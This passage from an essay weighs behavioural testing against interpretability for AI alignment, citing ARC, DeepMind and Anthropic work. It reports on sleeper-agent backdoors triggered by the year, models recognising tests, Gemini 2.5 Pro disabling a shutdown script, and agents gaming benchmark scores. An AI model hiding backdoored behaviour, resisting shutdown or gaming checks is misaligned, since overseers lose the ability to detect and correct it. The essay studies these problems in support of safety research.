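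Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that shows why more training may not help. Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. If no training prompt triggers the bad behaviour, the model's outputs are already good, so training is unlikely to change the weights responsible much. In follow-up work, researchers trained linear probes to detect from the activations whether the trigger was present, with an AUC above 0.99. However, they already knew there was a trigger to look for, and detecting it did not remove the behaviour.

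Hoogland argues more broadly for theory with an example from the history of engineering. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded in Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and asked for research into how steam behaves at higher pressures. The theory that explained this took decades to develop. Hoogland thinks AI developers are likewise pushing their systems into conditions that nobody understands.

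The example also supports working on behaviour, because the valves and pressure tests came before the theory. But if models can recognise a test and behave well only until it ends, which boilers cannot do, testing will protect people less well than it did with boilers.

Hoogland also points out that current alignment methods are standard training methods applied to different data. The two sides could therefore agree that alignment needs a theory of data, but they would still disagree about whether that theory can link data directly to behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it has to include internal structure, because they doubt that standard tests can provide assurances about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

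### Estimating behaviour without running the model

The most ambitious programme of this kind is at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which says it is trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program does what it should. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, returned to lead it in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods, including better training, monitoring and evaluation, will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

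ARC wants to predict what a network will do by analysing how it works, using less computation than running it many times. For example, suppose a program generates 30 random bits and sounds an alarm only if they are all ones. You could run it a million times and probably never hear the alarm. But if you read the program, you could multiply ½ by itself 30 times and work out that the alarm sounds about once in a billion runs. A neural network is much harder to analyse because the quantities it computes depend on one another in complicated ways. ARC hopes that a computer could learn the explanation by gradient descent, just as it learned the network.

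This assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but gives the second less than even odds. Overall, he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

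People could use an explanation of this kind to estimate the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply if the model began an attempt to take over. The explanation would not describe what the model wants, and Christiano says the word "trying" would never appear in the results. ARC therefore studies internals to predict behaviour, which someone who thinks only behaviour matters could fully support. Its approach also avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about length, since nobody would have to read the explanation.

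A method that explains only what makes a model perform well might leave out scheming, because scheming need not improve performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a version of this objection, arguing that the method would have to explain scheming without also explaining everything else irrelevant to performance. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

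### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) says that progress towards such an account had disappointed the team, and that most existing methods struggle with long chains of thought and with AI agents. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help within two to five.

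They now judge research by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that resemble problems they expect in future ones. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers made the test useful again while understanding little of the model's internals.

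In another case, the team did not need to examine the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Supporters of the ambitious programme reply that a proxy task can reward the wrong thing. In a personal blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh tells researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to "moving the metric". That choice seems too stark, because the Sonnet result involved some of both. But Nanda and colleagues accept that proxy tasks carry this risk. They note that a lie detector that caught only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark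 and still miss strategic deception.

A better reason to continue the ambitious work is Christiano's argument that the practical methods could all fail together. Capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details of training. If so, every method that relies on those adjustments will stop working at about the same time. Nanda and colleagues call the ambitious programme "one bet among several". They argue that one more researcher would usually achieve more by working on proxy tasks, which is compatible with a smaller group continuing the ambitious work.

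### Time, access and other people's work

Both sides argue from the shortage of time. In April 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, a full theory would come too late, which favours methods that already help. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If existing methods fail, he expects people to gain only months or years by slowing down and to spend much of that time on emergencies, so they would need a theory that somebody had already started. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, so less time would be lost in trying it.

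Access to weights affects who should do which work. Outside auditors often cannot see a proprietary model's activations, so a behavioural method may be their only option. Reis and La Cava call for more open weights partly for this reason. The company that built the model can see its activations, so lack of access does not justify using only behavioural methods there. Even Chen and colleagues' agents, which received only behavioural scores, needed the weights to train the models. Barez and colleagues warn that if a model keeps learning after release, its test results describe an earlier version. A probe fitted to the earlier version's activations has the same limitation, so access to the weights does not solve this problem.

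The value of another researcher also depends on how many people already do similar work. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on ARC's kind of explanation. One more person could make a large difference there, if the approach can work at all.

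AI agents may change how researchers should divide their effort. If agents can improve a model's benchmark scores for $4 an hour, people could spend more of their time building better benchmarks and working on problems that no benchmark covers. Giving agents those problems as well could be risky. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that where people find research hard to judge, agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices. A laboratory could then be wrongly confident that it had aligned its next model.

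Chen and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. This cheating is fairly easy to catch on a fixed benchmark, but an incorrect theory of a model's goals might be much harder to detect. ARC's work is easier to check than most theory because researchers can compare its estimates with the results of running the network, at least for events common enough to observe.

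### Which evidence each question needs

Choosing between the two kinds of research is easier when the question is specific. The middle column of the table lists the evidence to collect first, and the last column lists what to add if that evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Question | Evidence to collect first | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Will it refuse harmful requests? | Its responses to varied attacks, including kinds it did not meet in training | The same tests with its evaluation awareness suppressed |
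| What does it want? | Its choices where the likely goals conflict | An intervention on the suspected goal that changes its choices as predicted in new situations |
| Does it know something it is not saying? | Its answers to indirect questions, and the judgement of a model that knows the subject | A probe, backed up by interventions, if nobody else knows the answer |
| Is it choosing answers to mislead people? | Its answers to people who hold different beliefs | Evidence that it uses what it represents about those beliefs to select the answer |
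| Will it change after fine-tuning? | Tests on a copy fine-tuned with the same data | Weights and gradients if the data are not yet available, and a theory of how representations change if the update is large |
| How often will it fail in very rare cases? | Enough runs to observe some failures | An estimate from its mechanism, which nobody can yet make for a large model |

Developers can already do most of what the middle column requires, but the last column is less certain. Barez and colleagues say researchers often assume that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, but that this assumption is "largely untested".

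A laboratory can sometimes replace the hard question of what a model's goal is with an easier one, such as whether the model would disable its monitoring if it had the chance, and build a test for that. The answer might be enough to decide whether to release the model next week. But it would cover only one of the things that the model's goal might lead it to do, and the laboratory would still have to think of the others.
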